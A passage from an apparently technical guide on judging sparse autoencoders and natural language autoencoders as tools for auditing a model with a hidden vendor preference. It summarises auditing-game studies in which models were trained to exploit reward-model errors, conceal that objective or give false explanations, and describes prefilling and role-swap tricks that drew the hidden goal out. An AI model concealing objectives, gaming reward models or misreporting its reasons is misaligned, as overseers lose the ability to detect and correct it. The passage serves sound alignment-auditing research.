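Suppose A beats B by 0.05 on SCR top-500, and B beats A by 0.02 on sae-probes with k=5. The SCR threshold is 3.93 × 0.022 ≈ 0.086, so the investigator should treat the two as tied on that metric. The sae-probes threshold is 3.93 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008, so B's lead is real. This leaves one real difference, in B's favour, rather than a disagreement between the metrics, even though A's lead was more than twice as large as B's.

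Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold is t × s × √(2/S), where s is now estimated from those runs and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This is about 2.27s for three runs each and 1.46s for five. Chanin's paper gives 1.6s and 1.0s, apparently because it omits a factor of √2. If s stayed at 0.022, five runs each would lower the SCR threshold to 0.032, so a gap of 0.05 between the averaged scores would count as real.

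The thresholds in the table don't transfer exactly to other SAEs. On an SAE for GPT-2 small, SCR top-500 had a standard deviation of 0.060, which puts the threshold at 0.24, higher than the SAE's average score of 0.22. Each threshold is also meant for a single comparison. If an investigator compares two equally good SAEs on ten independent metrics, there is a 40% chance that at least one difference exceeds its threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

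### Variation between training runs

These tests account only for reseeding noise. They can show that the developer's two trained SAEs, A and B, differ on a metric, but not that A's design is better than B's, because training the same design again produces a different SAE.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. The overlap seems to shrink as SAEs get larger. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of matching features fell from 91.8% for SAEs with 512 features to 54.5% for those with 32,768. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that change from run to run lie in regions of activation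 space that do recur, so two SAEs may be dividing up the same information differently. An investigator who finds a "favoured vendor" feature in one SAE might therefore find no single counterpart in a retrained one, even if the information is still there.

Variation between training runs affects some metrics more than others. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for five training runs on the same Gemma layer that Chanin used. For one configuration, accuracy on the 113 probing tasks with k=5 had a standard deviation of 0.002, about the same as Chanin's reseeding noise. For RAVEL disentanglement, the standard deviation was 0.009, roughly nine times the reseeding noise. With s = 0.009, 3.93s is about 0.035, so a RAVEL gap of 0.02 would be a real difference between two particular SAEs but very weak evidence of a difference between their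 designs.

An investigator limited to existing SAEs mainly needs the reseeding threshold, while a developer choosing a design to train for next year's audits needs the spread between training runs, which takes far more compute to measure.

### Scoring snapshots during training

Chanin's training test used two sets of SAEs. The first contained four deliberately different SAEs, using either the BatchTopK or Matryoshka design with 50 or 100 active features. He trained them on 1.5 billion tokens and scored 28 snapshots of each, excluding the untrained ones from the analysis. The second set contained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single training setting. He trained each variant three times, on 300 million tokens.

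Most scores rose during training, but TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever N was 50 or more. SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs at most settings, including the standard top-10, where it dropped by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A developer who trusted these falling scores would conclude that the SAEs needed less training.

A falling score doesn't prove that the metric is bad, though. An SAE could get better at what training rewards while getting worse at something an investigator needs, as Bazzani and Mossing found with NLAs. In the SAEBench paper, Karvonen and colleagues describe one way this could happen with SAEs. The pressure for sparsity can stop a "starts with S" feature from activating on some words that start with S, because another feature already covers them. So the decline is a reason to suspect SCR and TPP, but only a test with known answers can show whether they are at fault.

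Chanin also used the snapshots to measure how well each metric separates SAEs, dividing the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter between snapshots of the same one. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. For two of RAVEL's component scores it was 1.0 or less, so using them to pick the better SAE from one snapshot is roughly as reliable as guessing.

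Close variants were much harder to separate. With three training runs per variant, Chanin split each score's variance into parts due to the variant, the training seed and the choice of snapshot. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores: four basic training statistics such as reconstruction error, sae-probes at k=1 and k=5, and RAVEL disentanglement. For ordinary sparse probing at k=1, the variant accounted for 5% and the training seed for 71%. Nine of the 34 scores put a different variant first in each of the three runs, but a score that picked winners at random would do so 38% of the time, so the variance shares are better evidence.

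### How far the metrics agree

Chanin also compared how different scores ranked the SAEs, leaving out scores whose jitter exceeded the spread between SAEs. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four close variants.

He calls an average correlation of 0.44 broad agreement, which seems generous. With four SAEs, the orders A, B, C, D and C, A, B, D have a correlation of 0.4 but disagree about which SAE is best. Many of the scores also come from the same metric at different settings, which probably raises the average. Four SAEs per set is also a small sample for either figure.

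A score whose ranking changes from one training run to the next, as it did for SCR top-10, is unlikely to agree consistently with any other score, so the 0.08 does not show that the metrics measure conflicting qualities. Even sparse probing at k=1 and at k=10 ranked the close variants differently, with a correlation of −0.4.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in automated interpretation scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) examines how the results of tests that switch features off depend on which token positions the evaluator selects. Metrics also agreed weakly in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for image models, where only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction.

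A higher score on one of these benchmarks is therefore almost no reason to choose one SAE over a close variant. It makes more sense to choose the SAE that covers the right layer, or the one whose feature descriptions somebody has already checked. When the SAEs are very different, a clear gap on sae-probes is some reason to prefer the higher-scoring one.

### Scoring SAEs whose true features are known

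A metric can be repeatable and separate SAEs well while measuring the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin needed activations whose true features he knew. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, had built an artificial source of activations with 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. To make an activation, a program decides which features are on, gives each a strength, and adds up the results:

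a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here d is a feature's direction, c is its strength (zero when the feature is off) and b is a constant. About 34 features are on at a time. Some are on far more often than others, and about two thirds are arranged in trees to mimic how concepts nest. If the features had meanings, "dog" could be on only when "animal" was on, and "dog" and "bird" could never be on together.

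Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had room for only 4,096 features, too few to learn all the true ones. His main measure of true quality pairs SAE features with true features one to one and averages the cosine similarity of their directions, where 1 is a perfect match. He then checked whether SAEs that matched the true features better also scored higher on artificial versions of the benchmark tasks.

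Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs had room for. It is less useful near the top of the scale. On single-feature tasks at k=16, almost every SAE scored above 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP top-10 had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at top-10 but −0.64 at top-500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and even on SCR top-10 it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A gap of 0.05 on SCR top-500 was too small to trust, but even a gap of 0.2 would be no reason to choose A, because better SAEs tended to score lower on that metric.

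This makes it hard to defend SCR's decline during training as an accurate reading, at least for large N. The case against TPP is more mixed. At top-500, TPP correlated at 0.60 with the match in directions but at −0.49 with a second measure, which checks whether features switch on at the right times. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics, and an investigator loses little by doing so because sae-probes is available.

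Reconstruction error passed the other tests easily but fails this one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the artificial activations best but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs did the reverse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment with artificial data, in which three of four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

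These results also bear on SAEBench's finding that Matryoshka SAEs are best at keeping concepts apart. Karvonen and colleagues singled out SCR for showing clear differences between designs and noted that sparse probing showed few, which is nearly the opposite of Chanin's advice. Matryoshka SAEs also did better than other designs on RAVEL and on the true match in SynthSAEBench, so the finding does not depend on SCR and TPP alone. However, when Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the SynthSAEBench data with their own settings, Matryoshka came last, with an average match of 0.31 at 20 active features against 0.64 for the best design. So the ranking of designs can depend on how researchers train them, even on data where the true features are known.

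### Metrics that the synthetic test could not cover

Chanin could not test automated interpretation on artificial activations because they don't come from text. He also could not test RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit, and he left out SAEBench's unlearning and absorption tests. The artificial data assumes that every feature is a single straight direction, which some concepts in real models may not fit.

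Chanin ran a cruder check on automated interpretation and RAVEL by damaging a real SAE. When he shuffled the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild activations, RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Automated interpretation stayed at 0.790 because it depends only on when features activate, so an investigator who plans to steer with an SAE can't rely on its automated interpretation score. An SAE with random weights and the same sparsity still scored 0.694 on automated interpretation, so a seemingly good score of 0.7 may reflect no learning.

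RAVEL scores seem to reflect learning, but the gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one is smaller than most users would expect. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. These scored 0.73 on RAVEL, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.87 on automated interpretation, against 0.90. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal. When the team fixed the random directions completely, the RAVEL score fell to between 0.55 and 0.59.

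### Checklist for comparing two scores

1. Fix the metric's settings (k, N, the judging model) before looking at results, then repeat the comparison at a neighbouring setting. If the winner changes, discard the comparison.
2. Score at least one of the SAEs five times with different seeds and calculate the standard deviation s. Chanin's reseeding study took about ten GPU-hours per SAE for all six metrics.
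3. Treat a gap between two single scores as a tie if it is below 3.93s. With five scores for each SAE, use 1.46s.
4. To compare designs, train each one at least three times and use the spread between training runs.
5. Score a random SAE of the same size and sparsity, and judge the other scores by their distance from it.
6. Leave out SCR and TPP. Prefer sae-probes and RAVEL disentanglement, and don't use reconstruction error alone as a measure of quality.

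## Finding out why reliable scores still disagree

Suppose the investigator has scored both SAEs for the purchasing assistant several times, and A reliably scores higher on automated interpretation while B reliably scores higher on steering. Scoring them again won't resolve the disagreement, because the two scores probably measure different properties. The investigator has to work out which property the audit needs. Researchers have looked closely at two such conflicts. SAE features that are easy to understand may not steer well, and NLA descriptions that reconstruct an activation may not be true.

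### Readable features and features that steer

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more understandable features are also better for steering. If so, developers could save time by judging SAEs with automated interpretation, which took about eight minutes per SAE on the smallest model in the study, while the steering test took about 15 hours.

The team trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three open models, five designs and six sparsity levels (about 50 to 820 active features per token). They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each. For the interpretation score, a language model described a feature after reading 15 passages, then predicted which of 14 other passages activate it. For the steering score, the team added the feature's direction at six strengths while the open model answered ten instructions. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and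 scored the answers to the other five.

Kendall's coefficient between the two scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). If we ignore ties, about 65% of pairs of SAEs have the same order on both scores, compared with the 50% expected if the scores were unrelated. An investigator who picked the more interpretable of two SAEs would therefore get the worse one for steering about a third of the time.

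The team then compared SAEs only within groups that shared a model, a design or a sparsity level. The average coefficient was 0.33 for SAEs with the same model, 0.26 for the same design and 0.17 for the same sparsity. The confidence interval for the 0.17 includes zero, so some of the overall agreement may come from sparser SAEs doing better on both scores. The coefficient was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 for those with about 520 active features, but with 15 SAEs per level, only the 0.54 is clearly different from zero.

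Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, since Chanin found that automated interpretation only modestly separates even very different SAEs. But the two scores also measure different parts of the SAE. Chanin's shuffling test showed that automated interpretation scores don't depend on the directions used for steering. A "favoured vendor" feature could therefore activate on exactly the right passages and still have little effect on the recommendation when the investigator adds its direction.

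Wang and colleagues therefore tried choosing features by their effect on the model's output. They gave the model a neutral opening, amplified one feature tenfold, and measured the change in

C = −log p

where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a feature raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. Features with large changes in either direction were the candidates for steering.

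This selection raised the average steering score, which has a maximum of 2, from 0.13 to 0.33 on the smallest model, 0.17 to 0.40 on the middle one and 0.14 to 0.29 on the largest. The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the best earlier selection method, but its average scores for the three models imply about 30%. The team tried several subsets of features per SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the gains.

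Interpretability had a correlation of −0.069 with the percentage gain in steering score from selection. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the features that steer best, but they didn't correlate interpretability with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises the score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.30. The more interpretable SAE still steers better, even though its score rose by 100% and the other's by 200%. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but it may still predict how well an SAE steers with well-chosen features.

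Selecting features that steer well also helps an investigator less than it improves the benchmark score. Dropping weak features raises the benchmark average whatever concepts they represent, but an investigator testing whether "favoured vendor" causes the Oakmere recommendations needs a feature for that concept, however well other features steer. If several features seem to cover the concept, it makes sense to choose the one with the largest effect on the output. If only one does and it steers badly, a difference-in-means direction from contrasting examples may work better.

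### What NLA training rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an NLA's two models together: the verbaliser, which writes a description z of an activation h, and the reconstructor R, which rebuilds h from z. The aim is to minimise

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where E is the average over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for them. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, for example, it writes eight descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. In the same notation, the score that developers report is

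FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation.

Both formulas compare lists of numbers, and neither has a term for whether the description is true. Suppose one description correctly calls Oakmere a German firm and has an error of 0.31, while another wrongly calls it Dutch and has an error of 0.30. Training favours the second. The objective doesn't require readable text either. The verbaliser writes in English because it first learns to imitate summaries written by a Claude model, called a warm start, and is then penalised for drifting from that starting point. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text while FVE went up.

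False statements survive training partly because many of them hardly affect the reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured this on a published NLA for a small Qwen model by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Reconstruction from the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the changes made a detectable difference. The true figure is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time.

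The reconstructor can also learn to use a false statement as a code. If the verbaliser always writes "Dutch" when the activation represents a German firm, the reconstructor can learn that "Dutch" means German, which lowers its error. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data whose true content was known. A second reconstructor, trained separately, could make little use of the codes but still responded to true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but it can't rule out codes like "Dutch" for "German", which would survive translation.

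FVE can be a poor measure of whether an NLA's claims are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA that began training from implausible claims reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the standard NLA's 0.70. Yet a language model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's final claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's. Reinforcement learning had raised the share slightly for the first NLA, from 0.08%, and lowered it for the standard one, from 21%. Even the implausible starting descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of what it needed. Both NLAs described a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy may be better for larger models.

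### Tests that got worse while reconstruction improved

Bazzani and Mossing trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, three with each of four recipes, and tracked several test scores during training. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that the scores diverged, although reconstruction kept improving.

| Test | What the description has to reveal | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|
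| Historical period | Which of three eras a piece of prose comes from | Fell |
| Mathematics | A plausible method for a problem the model answered without written working | Fell |
| Blog author's age | Which of three age groups the author belongs to | Stayed flat |
| Hint influence | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | Stayed flat |
| Secret word | A word that the model was trained to keep secret | Rose for most of training |
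| Added concept | A concept that the researchers injected into the activations | Rose for most of training |

The historical period, author's age and hint tests were designed to resemble audit tasks, while the other three are simpler diagnostic tests. On the historical period and age tests, Qwen3-8B usually answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself, so the descriptions revealed information that the model did not report when asked directly.

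Bazzani and Mossing suggest three explanations, each of which fits different rows of the table. The first is that the information may not be in the activations. The hint test concerns what the model would have answered without the hint, and one activation may contain little information about that. They cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. If this explanation is right, neither longer training nor a better NLA will help, and the investigator should just remove the hint and run the model again.

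Alternatively, the information may be in the activations but contribute little to reconstruction. A description has limited space, so as training continues, details that reduce reconstruction error can displace details that an investigator wants. Bazzani and Mossing offer this explanation for the falling scores on historical period and mathematics. The remedy would be to change what training rewards or use an earlier version of the NLA.

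The remaining possibility is that training rewards including the information, but the NLA has not yet learned to do so. The scores for secret words and added concepts rose for most of training, so longer or better training might raise them further.

Changing the reward isn't straightforward either. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the NLA made fewer of them, apparently because its descriptions became vaguer. The standard NLA said one passage about a Korean-language event involved UC Berkeley and Loyola, although the text mentioned Cornell gift cards. The NLA trained with the penalty mentioned only a likely university setting. The second description would score higher on accuracy, but it is no more useful to someone who wants to know which university. Applying the reward for true claims only in a final 50 steps worked better. Claims became substantially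 more accurate, with little harm on the other tests, except that the NLA detected added concepts less often.

### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

A description can be specific enough to show which activation it belongs to and still be wrong about what the activation contains. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* measures these two properties separately on one published NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The test used the NLA's own reconstructor to convert each candidate description into an activation, then chose the candidate whose result was closer to the real activation. This favours the NLA, since a human reader never sees the real activation and didn't train alongside the verbaliser.

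For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the original description with descriptions of eight other conversations, and the original won all 320 comparisons. In a harder version, a language model changed one claim in the original and left nearly everything else alone. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance. On 35 conversations, the original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time (confidence interval 47% to 73%), compared with 50% for guessing.

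A single false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. An investigator therefore can't use the reconstruction score to decide between "the assistant favours Oakmere" and "the assistant favours Oakdale", even if the score is excellent at matching descriptions to transcripts.

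However, the 60.2% result depends on the assumption that the NLA's original description is true, which other studies give good reason to doubt. If the original claim was already false, the altered version replaced one false claim with another, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor either. Such cases may partly explain why the result is close to 50%. The test also covers only claims about the text of the conversation, which an investigator can check by reading it. Claims about what the model intends are harder to check and matter more in an audit.

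*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a conceptual reason to expect problems with those claims too. Suppose a description makes two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with a false one about estimating the reader's social class, would then have little effect on the score. To find out whether the model is softening bad news or estimating social class, a researcher would have to change the activation and see what happens to the model's replies.

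### Evidence that the descriptions are still informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require descriptions to be true, but argue that they become more informative anyway. They tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, and scores generally rose with training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is another reason not to rank NLAs by FVE.

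More informative descriptions can also contain more false claims. Suppose an early description makes four claims, two of them true, and a later one makes ten claims, four of them true. The later description contains twice as many true claims, but its accuracy has dropped from 50% to 40%. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, a separate language model could predict more from the descriptions, but the descriptions also contained more claims that the text did not support. By contrast, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly constant during training. Neither study found that training made false claims rarer.

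The finding that repeated claims are more often true partly supports Anthropic's advice to read for themes. But a claim repeated at ten neighbouring tokens is weaker evidence than ten independent reports, because the activations come from almost the same text. If something in a purchasing request causes the NLA to describe Oakmere as Dutch at one token, the same claim may well appear at the next nine.

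Reading for themes has also led to a confirmed discovery. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any obvious cue. The first plausible cue was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They suspected bad training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language. NLAs also helped an AI agent in an auditing game. A sceptic can accept these results, because in the language case the training data confirmed the explanation and the researchers needed the NLA only for clues about where to look.

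The disagreement is sharper where no such confirmation exists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this down. They could not observe the suspicion directly, so they made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. The NLA's reports generally changed in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that an activation representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. The objection seems right about the claim that the model holds this belief. The reports could still be useful for comparing prompts, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

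### Diagnosing a conflict between two scores

Suppose the developer has kept two versions of an NLA for the purchasing assistant, one from step 100 of training and one from step 500. The later version has the higher FVE and is better at revealing secret words, but the earlier one is better at identifying historical periods. The investigator can work through three questions for each pair of scores that disagree.

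1. **What does each score reward?** The easiest way to find out is to damage the tool's output in a way that would matter in the audit. The investigator could take fifty descriptions that name a supplier, swap in a different supplier, and recompute the reconstruction error. If it hardly changes, FVE is no guide to whether the NLA names the right supplier.

2. **On what data?** Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA on web pages, and a version that reconstructs web pages best may not be best on purchasing requests. The investigator should rescore both versions on the assistant's own transcripts. If the same version now wins on both scores, the conflict came from the data.

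3. **For which user?** FVE measures how useful a description is to the reconstructor. In the hint test, the language model acting as judge also saw 48 other descriptions, labelled to show whether the hint had influenced the answer. Wang and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept in advance. An investigator looking for an unknown flaw has neither labelled descriptions nor a known concept to tune for, so such scores may overstate what the tool offers.

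The investigator then keeps the score whose task is closest to the audit question. The Oakmere preference resembles a secret word, because training put it into the model and the assistant denies it. The secret-word score is therefore the better guide, and it favours the version from step 500. If the developer instead wants to know whether the assistant gives worse advice to customers whose writing suggests inexperience, the historical-period test is closer, because in both cases the model infers something about a writer that the text doesn't mention. The version from step 100 is then the better choice.

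Sometimes neither score measures anything close to the investigator's task. The investigator can then write a small test before choosing. For example, they could take fifty purchasing transcripts, remove a fact that the model's activations should still contain, and count how often each version recovers it. In other cases, each score is relevant to a different part of the work. With the two SAEs, the investigator could search A's more readable features for suspected causes and use B's directions to test them.

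## Measuring what a tool adds to an investigation

A test on fifty transcripts can show how often an NLA recovers a missing fact, but the investigator might have found that fact without it. To measure what a tool adds, researchers run auditing games with and without it.

In an Oakmere game, some investigators would get only baseline tools such as chat, and others would get those tools plus an SAE. A grader who knows the answer would mark each report right or wrong. The SAE's uplift would be the difference between the two groups' success rates.

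The grading rule affects the uplift, because a tool may help investigators notice that the assistant favours Oakmere without helping them explain why. The baseline usually affects it more. Suppose investigators who only ask direct questions succeed in 20% of runs, and an SAE raises this to 60%. Investigators who also use prefilling succeed in 70%, with or without the SAE. The SAE's uplift is then 40 points for investigators who only ask direct questions and zero for those who already know how to prefill.

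### Four teams and a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that later studies have reused. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores replies roughly as a person would. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. Only the documents connected those five to the rest, so exploiting them is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believes reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it never to reveal this objective.

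Four teams investigated the model with different levels of access, and one team could not see any training data. After some open-ended work, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

Four teams are too few to prove much. If data access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team without data. But the way the successful teams worked also supports the conclusion that data access helped. They found the small set of documents about reward models, then either read the list of errors in them or asked the model for everything it knew on the subject.

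The contribution of SAEs is less clear. One researcher on the best-performing team found the documents after 90 minutes. The team had prompted the model with sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active SAE features. At first the designers thought the SAE had extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the documents just as well.

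The SAE was more useful to an investigator who had noticed only an odd reply. Searching the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe returns more recipes. Some of the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe are for reward-model errors, and the researchers showed that these features caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off. This is the best evidence for SAEs in the game, although the search baseline could have been stronger. An investigator might also have found the documents about reward-model errors by searching for reasons to put chocolate in savoury food.

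Prompting also got further than the investigators expected. When they prefilled the reply with the opening of a supposed hidden scratchpad, the model sometimes wrote that it must avoid mentioning reward models. The researchers also had it write both sides of a conversation. It had been trained to keep secrets only in the assistant's role, and when writing as the user it eventually asked a question that bore directly on its own behaviour. Anthropic concluded that the work did not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

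### Replacing the teams with agents

People cannot play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. In 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the game to an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. The agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions it succeeded in 13% of runs, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the team ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

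That 29-point gain came from repeating the investigation, without any new tool. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a set of reading-group notes on the study, Boyer (2025) reports that each run took three to eight hours and that the combining agent could start with ten reports. If ten independent runs each have a 13% chance of success, at least one succeeds 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75% of the time. The actual 42% is much lower, so either the runs tended to fail together or the combining agent often overlooked a correct report.

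The team also tested the agent with some of its tools removed. Semantic search and interpretability were the most important, and Boyer interprets the results to mean that the agent needed at least one of them to win. This matches the human game, where both led to the same documents. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target model's own data and failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE that worked may therefore have been a complicated way to search those documents. If the Oakmere flaw came from a few thousand purchase records, an SAE trained on general web text might not help find it.

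The success rates may also be somewhat high for this kind of agent, because the team developed and tested it on the same game.

### NLAs on the same kind of model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game in 2026 with an SAE and an NLA trained only on generic data, so neither tool could have learned about the invented documents from that training. The NLA could still have inherited knowledge of them, because it started as a copy of the target model, as it would in a real audit. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the published game. To win, the agent had to establish that the target model had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

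Anthropic reports that, without access to training data, agents won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA on the reply. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The NLA raised the win rate by about ten percentage points, which is substantial compared with 3%, but agents using it still failed in at least 85% of runs.

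How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. With data from every stage of training, the NLA again raised the success rate. With only the data from the earliest stage, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents limited to this early data outperformed agents with all of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents assumed that bad behaviour comes from the later stages and searched mainly there when they could. With only the early data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

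The SAE did not reliably help in any of these settings. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward-model error.

The NLA result depends partly on a favourable choice of layer. The team read activations from a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model errors. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive behind them. An investigator looking for an unknown flaw would have no such research and might choose the wrong layer.

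The team also extended the earlier grading rule, which gave too little credit to reports in which the agent inferred the motive from the model's internals. They adjusted the new rule until it matched their own grades on 22 reports, then applied it unchanged to every run. The change seems reasonable, but it probably helps NLAs more than SAEs, because an agent can quote a motive directly from an NLA's text output. NLAs made no significant difference on the other part of the task, which was to list the model's odd habits.

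The 12% to 15% is similar to the 13% that Bricken and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different agents, software and tools, so the similarity is not evidence that an NLA can replace access to training data.

### When the model would have answered anyway

*Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a post by the developers of the Pando benchmark, criticizes many model organisms for giving the answer when simply asked. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured a similar effect by having an auditing agent with only black-box tools look for planted biases. The agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the target model's written reasoning openly used the bias.

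A white-box tool can look better than it is when the investigator can also question the model. Suppose an SAE lists "allegiance", the investigator asks the assistant about its loyalties, and it admits to favouring Oakmere. If it would have admitted this to anyone who asked about loyalty, the investigator only needed to ask that question, not to look at the model's internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and control for it by training models to give true explanations of their decisions, false explanations, or none.

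They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each model decided whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a situation violates a policy. Every case has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and fuel economy, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. For example, a model might recommend a black car if it does more than 35 miles per gallon and a white one if it does less. They trained 20 models, each with a new rule, for each combination of subject, type of explanation and number of fields in the rule (3 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 720).

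A third of the models also learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason based on fields that the rule doesn't use, so a model that decides by colour might cite the price. The remaining third learned only the answers.

The investigator consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen cases with the target model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those cases, and writes down a guess at the rule behind the decisions. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 other cases. The score is the share of those 90 cases on which GPT-4.1's answer matches the target model's decision. In the strongest prompting baseline, which uses prefilling, the target model continues from "yes, because" or "no, because", and GPT-5.1 reads the result.

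### A limit on the gain from white-box access

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which always sees X as well. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

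I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has the observed decisions, the explanation and the new case. If the output reveals nothing more, I is zero and even the best possible predictor does no better with the tool than without it.

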